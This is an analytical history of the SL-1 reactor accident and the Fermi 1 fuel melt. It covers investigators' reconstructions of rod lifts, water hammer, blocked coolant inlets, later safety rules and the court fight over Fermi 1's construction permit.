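To find out whether a person could lift the rod fast enough, General Electric hung a spare central blade in a pool of water and had several people pull it up with the tool from the accident. Pulling as hard as they could, they moved it from 16.7 to 20 inches in 45 to 50 milliseconds. Adding a second man made almost no difference. A "casual" but complete lift took 75 milliseconds, and a rod that stuck and then suddenly came free took 56. The tests left out the channel in which the real blade moved, so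 the times may be slightly too short.

General Electric then simulated the excursion on an analogue computer with different lifting speeds. The best fit for a steady lift was 125 milliseconds between those two heights, which is slower than the casual pull. In the simulation, a casual pull that kept going took the rod past 21 inches before the peak. A quick pull that someone cut short, or that carried the rod up to about 20 inches before it fell back, also fitted well. The tests show that a man could easily have caused the accident by hand, and they rule out a full-strength attempt to pull the rod right out. They do not show which of the remaining kinds of lift took place.

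The damage provides a separate check on the period. With a 5-millisecond period, the power would have risen slowly enough for heat to melt the surfaces of plates that survived. With a 3-millisecond period, nearly a fifth of the core's central section would have reached the vaporisation temperature, and General Electric expected this to cause a stronger metal-water reaction than the debris showed. A 4-millisecond period fitted both observations and the reactivity estimated from the rod's position.

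### Revising the energy estimate

The first estimates of the explosion's energy came from material it had thrown out. Investigators shook a metal fragment from the clothing of one of the dead men and measured its uranium and fission products. Assuming this piece of fuel was typical of the core, the Atomic Energy Commission's Board calculated 1.5 × 10¹⁸ fissions, or about 50 megawatt-seconds. It thought a much smaller release could not have done the damage. Estimates based on radioactivity in the air and on comparisons with deliberate excursions in test reactors ranged from 100 to 500 megawatt-seconds. A later estimate, based on cobalt in a piece of metal that had sat on top of a dummy fuel assembly, was 250 ± 80 megawatt-seconds.

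All of these methods required a large extrapolation. The most intense parts of the core released about three times as much energy per unit of uranium as the average, so an estimate based on a single fragment could be badly wrong. For the piece of metal above the core, analysts had to work back from the neutrons that reached it to what had happened in the fuel.

The flux wires that the day shift had installed removed most of this uncertainty. They were among the fuel plates when the power rose and had never been in a running reactor before, so all their radioactivity came from the accident. General Electric's staff recovered, identified and measured about 352 of the 476 cobalt pellets. The work was slow because the pellets had absorbed only about a ten-thousandth of the neutrons they were designed to absorb, and fission products had contaminated their surfaces. The readings added up to 78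 megawatt-seconds for the 16 central assemblies and 50 for the 24 outer ones. General Electric rounded the total to 130, with an uncertainty of 10.

The estimate is weakest at the centre of the core, where the neutrons were most intense and almost all the wires were lost or unidentifiable. General Electric relied there on one unlabelled wire, which it assigned to the centre because of how radioactive it was. Even so, the total agrees with the power calculation. A rise to 19 gigawatts with a 4-millisecond period releases at least 76 megawatt-seconds before the peak, which leaves a plausible amount to be released as the power fell.

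### The water hammer

The excursion explains the wrecked fuel but not what happened to the vessel, which had bulged in several places, sheared off its pipes and jumped about nine feet (2.7 metres) into the air. The Atomic Energy Commission's Board had estimated from the damage outside the vessel that the pressure inside might have reached 500 pounds per square inch (psi), about 34 times atmospheric pressure. General Electric found that it had been about 20 times that estimate.

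The cause was the water above the core. With the reactor cold and shut down, about seven feet of water stood over the fuel. An air space of 40 cubic feet, roughly two and a half feet deep, separated the water from the bolted lid. Steam forming in the core drove the whole column of water up through that space. The water struck the underside of the lid at about 160 feet (49 metres) a second, and the impact compressed it to about 10,000 psi. This effect, called water hammer, also makes pipes bang, on a far smaller scale, when someone shuts a tap quickly.

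A rough calculation gives the same figures. Steam pushing a seven-foot column of water at a steady 500 psi would accelerate it to about 160 feet a second over a distance of two and a half feet. When moving water stops abruptly against a rigid surface, the pressure is the water's density times its speed times the speed of sound in water, which here comes to slightly more than 10,000 psi. General Electric had worked in the other direction, first inferring the pressure from the crushed guide tubes, which would yield at 7,000 psi under a steady load and at a higher pressure under a sudden one, and then calculating how fast the water must have been moving.

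The impact threw the loose shield plugs, through which the rod drives passed, out of the lid at up to 50 feet a second. Several of them hit or went through the ceiling. The upward push on the lid lifted the vessel, which dropped back into its support two to four seconds after it began to rise. The Army tested a quarter-scale model of the vessel's upper end at its Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and produced many of the same distortions.

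The vessel's flight also helped explain how the men's belongings had become radioactive. Early investigators found activated copper and gold in a cigarette lighter screw, a watch strap buckle and a ring, and took this as evidence of a chain reaction. But seven feet of water would have stopped nearly all the neutrons from the initial burst. General Electric concluded that most of the activity came from delayed neutrons, emitted by fuel that the explosion had thrown out and by the core while the vessel was in the air.

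General Electric called the impact pressure "a new and hitherto unexpected effect". Less than 1% of the energy released caused all the mechanical damage, and the most destructive effects would not have occurred in an open-topped vessel. SL-1's partly filled vessel and heavy, tightly bolted lid were ideal for a water hammer. None of these features was unusual or dangerous by itself. Engineers were familiar with the physics of water hammer, but nobody had expected a fairly small excursion to cause one inside a reactor vessel.

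General Electric's report, by contrast, concluded that the reactor's behaviour during the excursion was consistent with current knowledge and that no new theory was needed. This is fair as a description of how the accident could be explained afterwards, but it overstates how complete that knowledge was. The same report calls the formation of steam under such sudden heating "little understood" and takes the 3-millisecond delay from experiments at SPERT, a group of test reactors in Idaho in which the AEC deliberately set off excursions. In General Electric's *Additional Analysis of the SL-1 Excursion* (November 1962), its engineers tried to build a general mathematical model of such events. They reported "some success" in applying it to earlier tests, but the model still needed several measured values that theory could not supply.

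Foreseeing the danger required much simpler physics. The operators had known since the first start-up that the central rod alone could make the reactor critical, and the formula for the reactor period was in standard use. It was hard to predict how violent an accident would be, but nobody needed that prediction to see that the rod should not be free to move so far.

### Why the rod went up

General Electric looked for causes other than a person lifting the rod and found none that fitted. Explosives experts from the Stanford Research Institute examined the core and ruled out a chemical charge. Radiation splits some water into hydrogen and oxygen, and enough hydrogen to explode could have collected under the lid in several hours. But an explosion there would have thrown out all the loose plugs and pulled up their rods, not just the central rod, which was the heaviest. General Electric conceded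 that it had no positive proof of a manual lift, but all its evidence pointed to one.

This left the question of why someone raised the rod 20 inches when the job called for about three. In May 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission's Board thought the least implausible answer was that the rod had stuck in its channel and come free while one or more men were pulling hard on it. The Board believed the rod had to travel more than 20 inches at close to the greatest speed a person could manage, estimated at about 24 inches a second. It considered such a movement extremely unlikely to happen by accident in any other way.

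General Electric's tests removed half of that argument. People pulling casually averaged 44 inches a second over the critical stretch, and people pulling hard averaged about 70, so the speed no longer needed a special explanation. The distance still did, and a rod that suddenly came free would account for it. Rods had stuck often that winter, but the central one had the best record of the five and had dropped normally on 23 December. Because the explosion had crushed the channel, investigators could not tell whether the blade had been tight in it beforehand. A stuck rod is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed in 1961.

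It could also have been a simple mistake. A full-strength pull takes a rod from the bottom to 20 inches in less than four-tenths of a second, so someone who jerked it too hard would have had almost no time to correct himself. A quick pull followed by an attempt to stop is one of the patterns that match the excursion. But the two senior men knew the job, and the lift was five times the limit they had learned. The evidence does not show who was holding the tool, or whether he knew why the limit existed.

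A deliberate act would also explain how far the rod moved, but the Board found nothing to support sabotage and thought it would have been an unlikely coincidence with the work in progress. It also found no sign that the men had departed from the prescribed way of working. General Electric declined to suggest motives. Its tests count against someone pulling on the rod with all his strength, but a slower deliberate lift would leave the same traces as an accidental one. A claim that one of the men meant to do it therefore needs evidence about the man, and neither investigation reported any.

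Poor design and management are consistent with all of these explanations, because they allowed a lift of any kind to destroy the reactor. The Board listed measures that might have prevented the accident, including a mechanical restraint, a procedure that explained the danger, more supervision, neutron instruments left on with an audible signal in the reactor room, and an operator in the control room to call out a warning.

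These measures would not have been equally effective. If the rod went up in one quick pull, an audible signal or a man in the control room would have been useless, because power peaked about a tenth of a second after the reactor went critical. They could have helped only if someone was raising the rod slowly, or had raised it too far before without harm. A better procedure might have prevented a mistake made in ignorance, but not a slip or a deliberate act, and perhaps not the sudden release of a stuck rod. A mechanical stop, if left in place, would have worked in every case.

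### The stuck-rod rule

Designers can also make the core itself safe against such a lift, so that the reactor stays shut down with its most effective control rod fully withdrawn and all the others inserted. Engineers usually call this requirement the stuck-rod rule, because it is normally meant to ensure that a scram works even if one rod fails to drop. It protects equally well against a person lifting a rod by hand, whatever the reason.

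SL-1 did not come close to meeting the rule, even before it lost any boron. Combustion Engineering estimated that the new core had a shutdown margin of 3.4%, while the central rod alone was worth at least 4.7%. Meeting the rule would have required a different arrangement, such as more rods with the worth spread more evenly among them. That would have conflicted with the Army's wish for a small, light and simple plant, but the designers would have had to resolve the conflict on paper before start-up.

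The official record shows the rule emerging in stages. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)'s Board recorded in 1961 that the central rod alone could make the reactor critical. It proposed no rule, because it thought specific recommendations were a matter for the agency's staff. General Electric's follow-up report of November 1962 included recommendations for the design and operation of future plants. In 1967 the AEC published draft design criteria for nuclear power plants, one of which required a shutdown margin greater than the worth of the most effective rod when fully withdrawn. The less specific criteria it adopted in 1971 call for an "appropriate margin for malfunctions such as stuck rods".

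SL-1 was a powerful argument for the rule, and people often describe the rule as a result of the accident. The 1971 criteria alone do not establish this, because they do not mention SL-1 and a designer who worried only about rods sticking in a scram would have arrived at the same requirement.

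## A safety addition that blocked the coolant: the Fermi 1 fuel melt

A safeguard that the designers had added caused the fuel melt at Fermi 1, whereas SL-1 had lacked a safeguard, a mechanical stop on its central rod. In 1959 the Fermi 1 designers lined part of the chamber below the core with zirconium sheets to help cool any molten fuel that fell into it. Two of the sheets came loose, and one of them covered the inlets through which liquid sodium reached several fuel bundles. On 5 October 1966 the fuel in two of those bundles partly melted. This is the third kind of gap between analysis and operation, in which a late change is made for safety and nobody analyses how the change itself could fail.

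### A core of separate channels

The project began in April 1951, when Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison agreed with the AEC to study whether industry could use nuclear power. Peters (1968), in *Development of the Primary System for the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, records that their first report favoured a fast breeder reactor with liquid fuel. The designers later switched to solid fuel. By 1953 the group had grown to 26 companies, mostly electric utilities, and wanted a nuclear fuel that could compete commercially with conventional ones. Atomic Power Development Associates (APDA), formed in 1955, did the engineering, and a sister organisation, the Power Reactor Development Company, held the licence.

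The core was only about 2.5 feet (76 cm) across. Its fuel pins were a sixth of an inch (4 mm) thick and were made of uranium alloyed with 10% molybdenum, bonded to zirconium cladding. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's status report, a fast reactor needs so little excess reactivity that two control rods are enough to run it.

The core held about a hundred subassemblies, each a group of pins inside its own metal casing. Sodium entered the vessel through 14-inch pipes and filled the inlet plenum, a chamber below the core, where a conical flow guide turned it upwards. It then passed through holes about 1.7 inches (43 mm) wide in the plates that supported the core, entered a nozzle at the foot of each subassembly, and flowed up between the pins.

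The casings gave each subassembly its own channel, so sodium could not flow from one to another. If something covered the inlet of one subassembly, sodium from its neighbours could not replace the lost flow.

Most of the plant's emergency equipment dealt with the loss of sodium from the whole reactor. Peters describes small auxiliary motors that could keep the main pumps turning, a reserve supply of sodium, and a second containment around the pipes. These measures kept sodium in the vessel and moving, but they could not help a subassembly whose own inlet was covered.

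### The zirconium segments

The zirconium liner was there in case those measures failed. If the core lost its coolant and melted, fuel would fall into the inlet plenum. *Meltdown Proof*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises nuclear safety, explains that the liner was meant to spread out the molten fuel so that it would cool. Zirconium suited this purpose because it melts at about 1,850°C, some 400°C above stainless steel.

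The liner consisted of six triangular segments, one on each sloping face of the flow guide, held on by zirconium screws (Costello, 1969, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, one of APDA's monthly reports). Touran (2022), a short safety lesson by a nuclear engineer, dates the addition to 1959, three years after the construction permit. The AEC's status report for that year described the plant's primary system as essentially complete.

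The segments made sense for the accident their designers had in mind. But during normal operation they sat in flowing sodium directly upstream of all the core's fuel inlets. The flow would carry a loose piece towards those inlets, holes that a flat sheet could cover. Anyone who asked what would happen if the screws or the sheet gave way could have seen this without a calculation.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* argues that asking this question at the design review could have prevented the melt. That argument relies partly on hindsight, since a reactor vessel contains many fastened parts and designers cannot study each one closely. But a part upstream of the fuel deserved more attention than most. The owners put guards on the inlets only after the accident, which suggests that nobody had considered a loose segment beforehand.

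Outside reviewers assessed the plant twice with the segments in place. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) covered a first licence limited to 1 MW (all power figures in this section are thermal). In November 1964 the committee approved operation up to 200 MW. The segments had no role in running the reactor, and reviewers concentrating on how the plant would survive a melted core would have counted them as a strength.

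### Troubles before October 1966

Fermi 1 was slow to reach useful power. Before loading fuel, its staff ran the sodium system as a test plant, including a trial at 1,000°F (540°C). After nuclear operation began, they had to replace the check valves, which stop sodium from flowing backwards. The metal bellows that sealed valves in the sodium system also failed repeatedly.

The steam generators were another weak point. In each one, a single metal wall separated sodium from water, which react violently with each other. The AEC's status report said that APDA had spent close to $1 million developing this design and had saved more than that by using it. The report also called for long-term tests and more information about corrosion on the water side. The trouble continued after the accident, and over the next two years the staff repaired welds, tested tubes they had plugged, fitted flow restrictors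 and dealt with water leaking from the generators' manifolds.

These faults did not cause the fuel melt, but the plant had so many minor defects that people could easily have mistaken an early sign of the melt, such as an odd temperature, for another defect.

The staff raised the power in steps, which Atomic Power Development Associates lists in its monthly reports. After first criticality in August 1963, they kept the reactor below 1 MW for more than two years. The AEC issued the 200 MW licence on 17 December 1965. The reactor reached 20 MW in January 1966, 67 MW on 1 April and 100 MW on 8 July. It did not exceed 100 MW before the accident, so Michigan News Source, a regional outlet, is wrong to say the plant had run at full power.

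The warnings during this climb came from thermocouples, electrical thermometers that measured the temperature of the sodium leaving individual subassemblies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, some read too high in June and again in August 1966.

Accounts differ on how the staff interpreted this. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that the staff suspected the thermocouples, while Touran writes that they suspected a blockage. Both may be true, since the staff then moved subassemblies to different positions in the core and restarted the reactor, which would have tested either idea.

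This was a reasonable experiment. If the high reading moved with the subassembly, the fault would be in the fuel, and if it stayed at the same position, in the thermocouple or the inlet below. But this reasoning held only if the cause did not move on its own. A loose sheet of metal could drop away from the support plate when the pumps stopped, and the sodium could carry it somewhere else when they restarted.

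The reactor's operation that summer suggests something like this happened. At 100 MW, a nearly complete blockage would have melted fuel more readily than the October blockage did at much lower power. Either the sheet covered less of the inlets in the summer, or the early readings had another cause. Nobody established when the sheet came loose.

### 5 October 1966

On 5 October the operators brought the reactor up slowly with the rearranged subassemblies in place, partly to see whether the high temperatures would return, and they did.

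Tashimo (1970), in *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi Reactor*, gives three observations that led to the shutdown. The control rods were further out of the core than they should have been for 31 MW. The sodium leaving several subassemblies was abnormally hot. Then a detector picked up a small amount of fission products, the radioactive fragments that intact cladding keeps inside the fuel.

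The rod position was the subtlest of these signs. If fuel in part of the core melts and moves away, the core loses reactivity, and operators must withdraw the rods to compensate. The melting fuel at Fermi 1 left the rods further out than the operators expected, whereas the loss of boron at SL-1 had left them further in. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that the Fermi 1 staff noted the unusual position without understanding it.

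Radiation alarms sounded, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. Tashimo describes the shutdown as orderly. Beyond Nuclear (2016), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, puts the event at 3:09 p.m. This must be the time of an alarm or the operators' response, because no instrument could show when the fuel began to melt. Nobody was hurt, and Michigan News Source reports that no elevated radiation escaped the plant.

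The crew tested the readings cautiously, at less than a third of the power they had reached in July, but the test's safety depended on when they stopped it. The high outlet temperatures had returned and the rods were out of position, which together gave the crew good reason to end the run. They shut down only after radiation showed that fuel had already failed.

Later accounts give different figures for the power. Touran gives about 30% of full power and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives 50%. Tashimo gives the most specific figure, 31 MW, which explains Touran's because it is 31% of the 100 MW that the plant had reached so far. It is only 15.5% of the 200 MW that the licence allowed and about 10% of the 300 MW that the designers had planned. The 50% figure is harder to support. It may come from the plant's highest level that summer, 100 MW, which was half the licensed power, rather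 than its level on the day.

### How a covered inlet melts fuel

Touran puts the loss of flow to the two damaged subassemblies at 97%. A simple heat balance shows what that means. The rise in temperature of the sodium equals the heat it takes up divided by its flow and its heat capacity:

ΔT = P / (ṁc)

where P is the power, ṁ is the mass of sodium passing each second and c is its specific heat. The AEC's status report gives planned sodium temperatures of 550°F at the inlet and 800°F at the outlet for operation at 300 MW, a rise of 250°F. At 31 MW, with the pumps at the same flow, the rise would be 250 × 31/300, or only 26°F (14°C). Cut the flow to 3% and the rise becomes 26/0.03, or about 860°F (480°C).

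Sodium that came in at 550°F would then leave at about 1,410°F (765°C). Sodium boils at 1,620°F (880°C). The outlet temperature is an average for the whole reactor, and sodium would boil in a subassembly that produced a quarter more heat than average. It would also boil in an average subassembly if the pumps ran at four-fifths of the assumed flow. Both are plausible, since subassemblies near the middle of a core receive more neutrons and so produce more heat, and the plant did not need full flow at such low power.

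Boiling makes the problem much worse because sodium vapour carries heat away poorly and takes up far more room than liquid sodium, so it pushes the remaining liquid out of the channel. The pins dry out while fission continues to heat them. Their uranium alloy melts at a little over 1,100°C, so once the liquid has gone, the fuel does not have to get much hotter to melt.

A blockage has to be nearly complete to do this. The pumps maintained the pressure below the core, and much of that pressure went into pushing sodium between the tightly packed pins, so narrowing the inlet would reduce the flow only slightly at first. Suppose, for illustration, that the inlet normally accounts for a tenth of a subassembly's resistance to flow, and that the resistance of an opening varies inversely with the square of its area. If a fraction *a* of the inlet area stays open, the flow falls to 1/√(1 + 0.1(1/*a*²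 − 1)) of its normal value.

| Share of inlet open | Share of normal flow | Rise in sodium temperature at 31 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 26°F |
| 50% | 88% | 29°F |
| 25% | 63% | 41°F |
| 10% | 30% | 85°F |
| 3% | 9% | 273°F |
| 1% | 3% | 817°F |

On these assumptions, covering three-quarters of an inlet at 31 MW makes the sodium only 15°F hotter than usual, which an operator could easily mistake for a small thermocouple error. At 100 MW the same blockage would add 48°F, which is more noticeable but still far from harmful. Such readings would fit the odd temperatures of the summer. Losing 97% of the flow requires covering about 99% of the inlet, so a sheet could lie across several inlets and melt the fuel above only some of them.

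Instruments that monitored the whole reactor could hardly detect any of this. If two subassemblies out of a hundred lose nearly all their flow, the total flow falls by at most 2%, and the mixed sodium leaving the vessel is at most half a degree Fahrenheit hotter. Neutron detectors measure the power of the whole core, which the control rods keep at the level the operators want.

Even a thermocouple directly above a blocked subassembly may read too low when the danger is greatest. Very little sodium comes out of a subassembly that has lost 97% of its flow, and it soon mixes with cooler sodium from the neighbouring subassemblies.

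Fission products are an unmistakable sign, but they escape only after the cladding has failed. Methods for detecting them were also undeveloped. The AEC's 1959 status report said that in fast reactors the problem of detecting ruptured fuel "has not been solved and requires attention". At Fermi 1 the detector worked well enough to prompt the shutdown but could not have prevented the damage.

### Finding the object

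The operators knew on 5 October that fuel had failed, but took almost a year to find a likely cause. Sodium is opaque, reacts with moist air, and becomes radioactive in a reactor, so nobody could simply open the vessel and look. To see into the inlet plenum, the staff had to remove subassemblies and lower a borescope, a long rigid viewing tube, through the shielding above the vessel and then through the 1.7-inch holes in the support plates.

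In September 1967 the staff saw an object in the plenum that they could not identify. Costello's *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1968) describes how, that November, they used a device on a chain to push it below a borescope based on an oil-industry design, then photographed it from straight above. The pictures showed a pie-shaped outline and what looked like a broad flat surface, big enough to have obstructed the coolant. Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio, examined pairs of photographs in a stereoscopic viewer and estimated that the object was slightly larger than 9 by 4 by 4 inches.

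The staff then tried repeatedly to punch out a sample but failed because they could not hold the object in the right place. They lowered a magnet, saw the object move slightly, and concluded that it was weakly magnetic. The clue was misleading because zirconium ordinarily shows no visible response to a magnet.

The object was too big to come up through the holes, so APDA worked on two removal methods in parallel. One was to cut the object into strips inside the reactor with a tool copied from one sold in hardware shops. The other was to cut into a 14-inch sodium pipe outside the reactor's shielding and draw the object out whole. The staff built a full mock-up of the lower vessel to practise on. They chose the pipe, and in March 1968 they removed a deformed sheet of zirconium, one of the six segments.

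This seemed to end the search. The staff believed the other five segments were still fixed to the flow guide and planned to remove them as a precaution. In November 1968 they drained the vessel and found that the segment on the guide's south face, which subassemblies had hidden until then, was missing too.

They found it on the north-east side, apparently clinging to the underside of the lower support plate. When someone inserted more viewing equipment for a better look, the equipment touched the segment, which fell to the floor. Costello reports that it had lain fully under four of the plate's holes and partly under eight more. It had a broader flat surface than the first segment. More than two years after the accident, APDA now thought this segment the likelier cause.

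### The damage in the fuel

By November 1967, the staff had shipped seven damaged or suspect subassemblies to Battelle's shielded laboratory. The two that had partly melted were M-098 and M-127. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that about 40% of one and 25% of the other melted. Together, that is about two-thirds of one subassembly, or less than 1% of the fuel in the core.

Some damage extended beyond the two casings. In M-122, which stood next to M-098, the laboratory found swollen end caps on pins in the row facing M-098. Heat had evidently crossed the casing walls. Sodium still flowing through the surrounding channels carried away the rest of the heat, and the damage spread no further.

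### Segments, inlets and what remains in doubt

Costello's inspection established that two of the flow guide's six original segments came off. Some accounts mention only one, usually the one that did the damage. Tashimo's summary concludes that one of the two loose pieces blocked the fuel, though it could give the impression that the flow guide only ever had two segments.

The number of blocked inlets depends on what counts as blocked. Tashimo says that inspection of the plenum and an analytical model pointed to partial blockage of four adjacent subassemblies, two of which melted. This is compatible with the flow calculation, in which a subassembly with a tenth of its inlet open keeps nearly a third of its flow. Costello counts the holes covered by the second segment where it lay in November 1968, four fully and eight partly.

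That position does not establish where the segment was during the accident, even though it also gives the number four. After removing the first segment in March 1968, the staff had inspected the plenum thoroughly and had not seen the second one there or anywhere else. APDA suggested that it might still have been on the flow guide at the time, or stuck in one of the inlet pipes where the borescope could not reach.

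If the second segment was still attached in March 1968, it cannot have blocked anything in October 1966, and the first segment would have caused the blockage. If it was in a pipe, it could have covered the inlets during the accident and dropped away when the pumps stopped. The segment's flat shape and the anomalies of that summer fit the pipe explanation, but neither proves it. APDA planned to measure the radioactivity of the segments to learn about their history.

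It is also only partly clear how the segments came loose. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports a theory that the pressure of the flowing sodium tore them away from their screws. Costello's inspection supports the idea that they tore away from the screws, because the screws were still in place on both bare faces. The first segment had bent as expected if the sodium had freed its lower edge and folded it back over the screw at its tip, but the second had bent the opposite way. A third segment, on the south-west face, had lost one of its bottom screws, so the fastenings were failing more widely.

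Even so, a zirconium segment almost certainly blocked the coolant, since two were loose below the core and each was large enough to cover several inlets. It is less certain which one did it, when it came off, and exactly which inlets it covered.

### Repair and restart

The staff detached the remaining segments from above with long tools. They lowered an electric arc through the holes in the support plate and melted the heads off the screws. They hoped the segments would then drop when tapped, but none did, so they pried them off the guide with another tool. To get the pieces out, they had to open the 14-inch pipe again. They planned to grip each segment inside the vessel with a jointed arm, which had a spine of 56 steel discs, and pass it to a separate device that would draw it out through the pipe. After the staff replaced discs worn down by earlier use, removing one segment took an hour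 and a half in practice runs on the mock-up.

Fermi 1 therefore restarted without the liner that was supposed to spread out molten fuel. The owners accepted slightly less protection against a complete meltdown to remove a known cause of a partial one. This was sensible because the liner could rarely have been useful and had sat in the coolant flow for a long time.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) lists the other changes. The owners installed two new instruments and fitted flow guards at the inlets of all subassemblies in the high-pressure region of the core. The committee agreed that the flow guards made the plant safer.

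One was a delayed-neutron monitor. If cladding fails, the fission products that emit delayed neutrons can get into the sodium, which carries them out of the core to where a detector can pick up their neutrons. The monitor gives a quicker sign of failed fuel, though still only after the failure.

The other was a computer system called the malfunction detection analyzer. Touran explains that it would calculate the core's expected reactivity every five seconds from the current power, flow and inlet temperature, and alert the operators if the actual value differed. It was meant to detect differences as small as two cents, or about 0.014% in reactivity (a cent is a hundredth of the delayed neutron fraction).

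In October 1966 the crew had the same information in a cruder form, as a rod position that looked wrong. The analyzer expressed it as a number with a set limit. It is doubtful that this would have saved the fuel. The analyzer might have caught the small change in reactivity as a subassembly overheated, but a much larger change would come only after fuel had begun to melt and move. It is more likely that the analyzer would have shortened the accident. The flow guards addressed the cause by making it harder for a loose object to block an inlet. Touran notes that most later sodium reactors have gone further, using nozzles with inlet holes in their sides so that a flat sheet cannot cover them all.

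The committee also discussed the siphon breakers, lines meant to stop a broken pipe from siphoning sodium out of the vessel. Each contained a narrow orifice that could clog without anyone noticing. The owners proposed a system to detect clogging during operation, and the committee decided that the owners did not need to enlarge or remove the orifices. Here the owners and reviewers were asking how a safety device might itself fail, a question that should have come up about the zirconium in 1959.

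In December 1969 the committee agreed that the reactor could run at up to 200 MW for a demonstration programme. The owners expected the tests to take about six months. Tashimo gave February 1970 as the target for full power, but the schedule slipped. Michigan News Source reports that the reactor was out of service for nearly four years, which puts its return later in 1970.

The approval covered little more than that programme. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said that extensive operation afterwards, or a change to another fuel such as uranium oxide, might warrant a more general review of the design. By 1972 the core was nearing the end of its useful life, and the owners shut the plant permanently rather than replace the core. According to the NRC, they stopped releasing radioactive gases in October 1973, when the primary sodium had yet to be removed from the site.

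## Whether Fermi 1's danger was foreseen, and how close it came to disaster

Fermi 1 had a zirconium liner because engineers had worried about fuel melting in fast reactors for more than ten years before the October 1966 accident. They foresaw this kind of accident but did not foresee that the liner itself could cause it by coming loose and covering the fuel inlets.

Someone who expects fuel to melt for some reason can build a stronger containment or choose a remote site, but only someone who knows the reason can remove it. *The Hypothetical Core Disruptive Accident* (Simpson, 1975), a set of lectures from a government laboratory at Hanford, Washington, points out that engineers need a specific accident in mind to design a containment, but once they have one, they usually eliminate its cause. The containment then has to deal with failed protective systems and with things nobody predicted,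 such as the loose zirconium.

### The EBR-I meltdown

The first accidental meltdown in an American reactor happened on 29 November 1955 at EBR-I, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho. Its reactivity had behaved oddly when the coolant flow was low relative to the power, and the staff were running a test to find out why. Touran (2022) explains that they had disabled the automatic scram that responds to a fast rise in power. The power rose faster than they expected. When someone ordered a shutdown, the operator pressed the button that moved the reflector slowly instead of the one that dropped it. (The reflector surrounds the core and sends escaping neutrons back into it.) Another automatic scram was still active, but the staff had set its limit too high to save the fuel.

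*Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the Idaho site, attributes the melt to bowing of the fuel pins. Clamps held the pins at both ends, and each pin bent towards its hotter side, which generally faces the middle of the core, where neutrons are most plentiful. A rise in power therefore drew the uranium closer together, which added reactivity and raised the power further.

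Touran describes a second effect that opposed the bowing. The plate holding the tops of the pins also heated up, more on its underside than on top, and curved, spreading the pins apart. But the fuel could heat up before the plate did, so in a fast test the bowing came first. In a slow test, the plate had time to counteract the bowing, and the core could seem stable.

The accident drew attention to the fact that squeezing the fuel together can add reactivity in any fast reactor. According to Simpson, a water-cooled reactor's fuel is already close to its most reactive arrangement, so disturbing it usually lowers the reactivity. A fast core would be most reactive if its fuel were packed solid, and designers spread the fuel out only to let coolant through. In 1956 the physicists Hans Bethe and J. H. Tait estimated how large an explosion would follow if a fast core collapsed, but not how likely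 a collapse was.

### The Advisory Committee's doubts

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had doubts about Fermi 1 before EBR-I melted. The designers presented their case for the reactor's safety and site in Atomic Power Development Associates' *Description and Some Safeguard Aspects of Proposed Developmental Fast Neutron Breeder Reactor* (25 July 1955). Four days later the committee wrote that the site was suitable for a contained power reactor, but that the designers would have to provide certain safeguards and develop specific technology to assure safe operation. It expanded on these reservations in a second letter on 6 June 1956, about six months after the meltdown.

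In 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained what had removed its doubts. Its explanation suggests that the EBR-I meltdown had made the committee's existing doubts more specific. The committee cited two later EBR-I cores, better data on how reactivity changes with temperature and power, and data on core distortions, all of which bear on questions the meltdown had raised. But it also cited operating experience from British and Soviet fast reactors, new information about the containment, and the Doppler effect, by which hotter uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons and so lowers the reactivity.

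AEC headquarters decided not to announce the EBR-I meltdown, and the public learned of it only when the news leaked in April 1956, three months after Fermi 1's owners had applied to build their reactor. The meltdown had a cause that engineers could remove, and EBR-I's next core, installed in 1957, had zirconium spacers and other features to hold the fuel rigid.

### Permission to build before proof of safety

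The AEC granted Fermi 1's construction permit on 4 August 1956 without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) described the committee's earlier report as "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's safety. About 1,800 people lived within five miles of the site and two million within thirty. On 31 August, three unions representing electrical, car and paper workers asked to intervene against the permit. After long hearings, the AEC confirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959.

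In its final decision on Fermi 1, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing large amounts of fission products, but it found "reasonable assurance" of safety for a provisional construction permit. The commissioners expected experiments and experience with other fast reactors to settle the question before the plant was finished, and noted that building and researching at the same time would save several years. Some people had urged the AEC to have a prototype built at a remote site first, in case large fast reactors behaved in unknown ways. The commissioners replied that nobody had shown a need for one, but that they would reconsider if research on melting fuel proved inconclusive.

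The unions appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington and won by two votes to one in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, AFL-CIO v. United States* (D.C. Circuit, 1960). Judge Edgerton held that the AEC had to make a full safety finding before it allowed construction. He added that Congress had not meant to let any reactor expose so many people to a possible disaster without compelling reasons.

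The Supreme Court reversed this in June 1961, with two justices dissenting. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended the two-step procedure. The AEC could therefore permit construction after a tentative finding about the "general type" of reactor, and make a definite one before granting the operating licence. He thought this sensible because the technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve a problem during construction that had seemed insoluble. He found nothing in the law about compelling reasons.

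### Would the money already spent matter?

The company expected to spend about $44 million. Edgerton argued that once investors had sunk that much into a reactor without assurance that it could run safely, the pressure to let it run "will be great and may be irresistible". Justice Douglas, dissenting in the Supreme Court, added that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. His version of the argument is stronger, because even commissioners who did not care about the investors would have had reason to justify their own decision.

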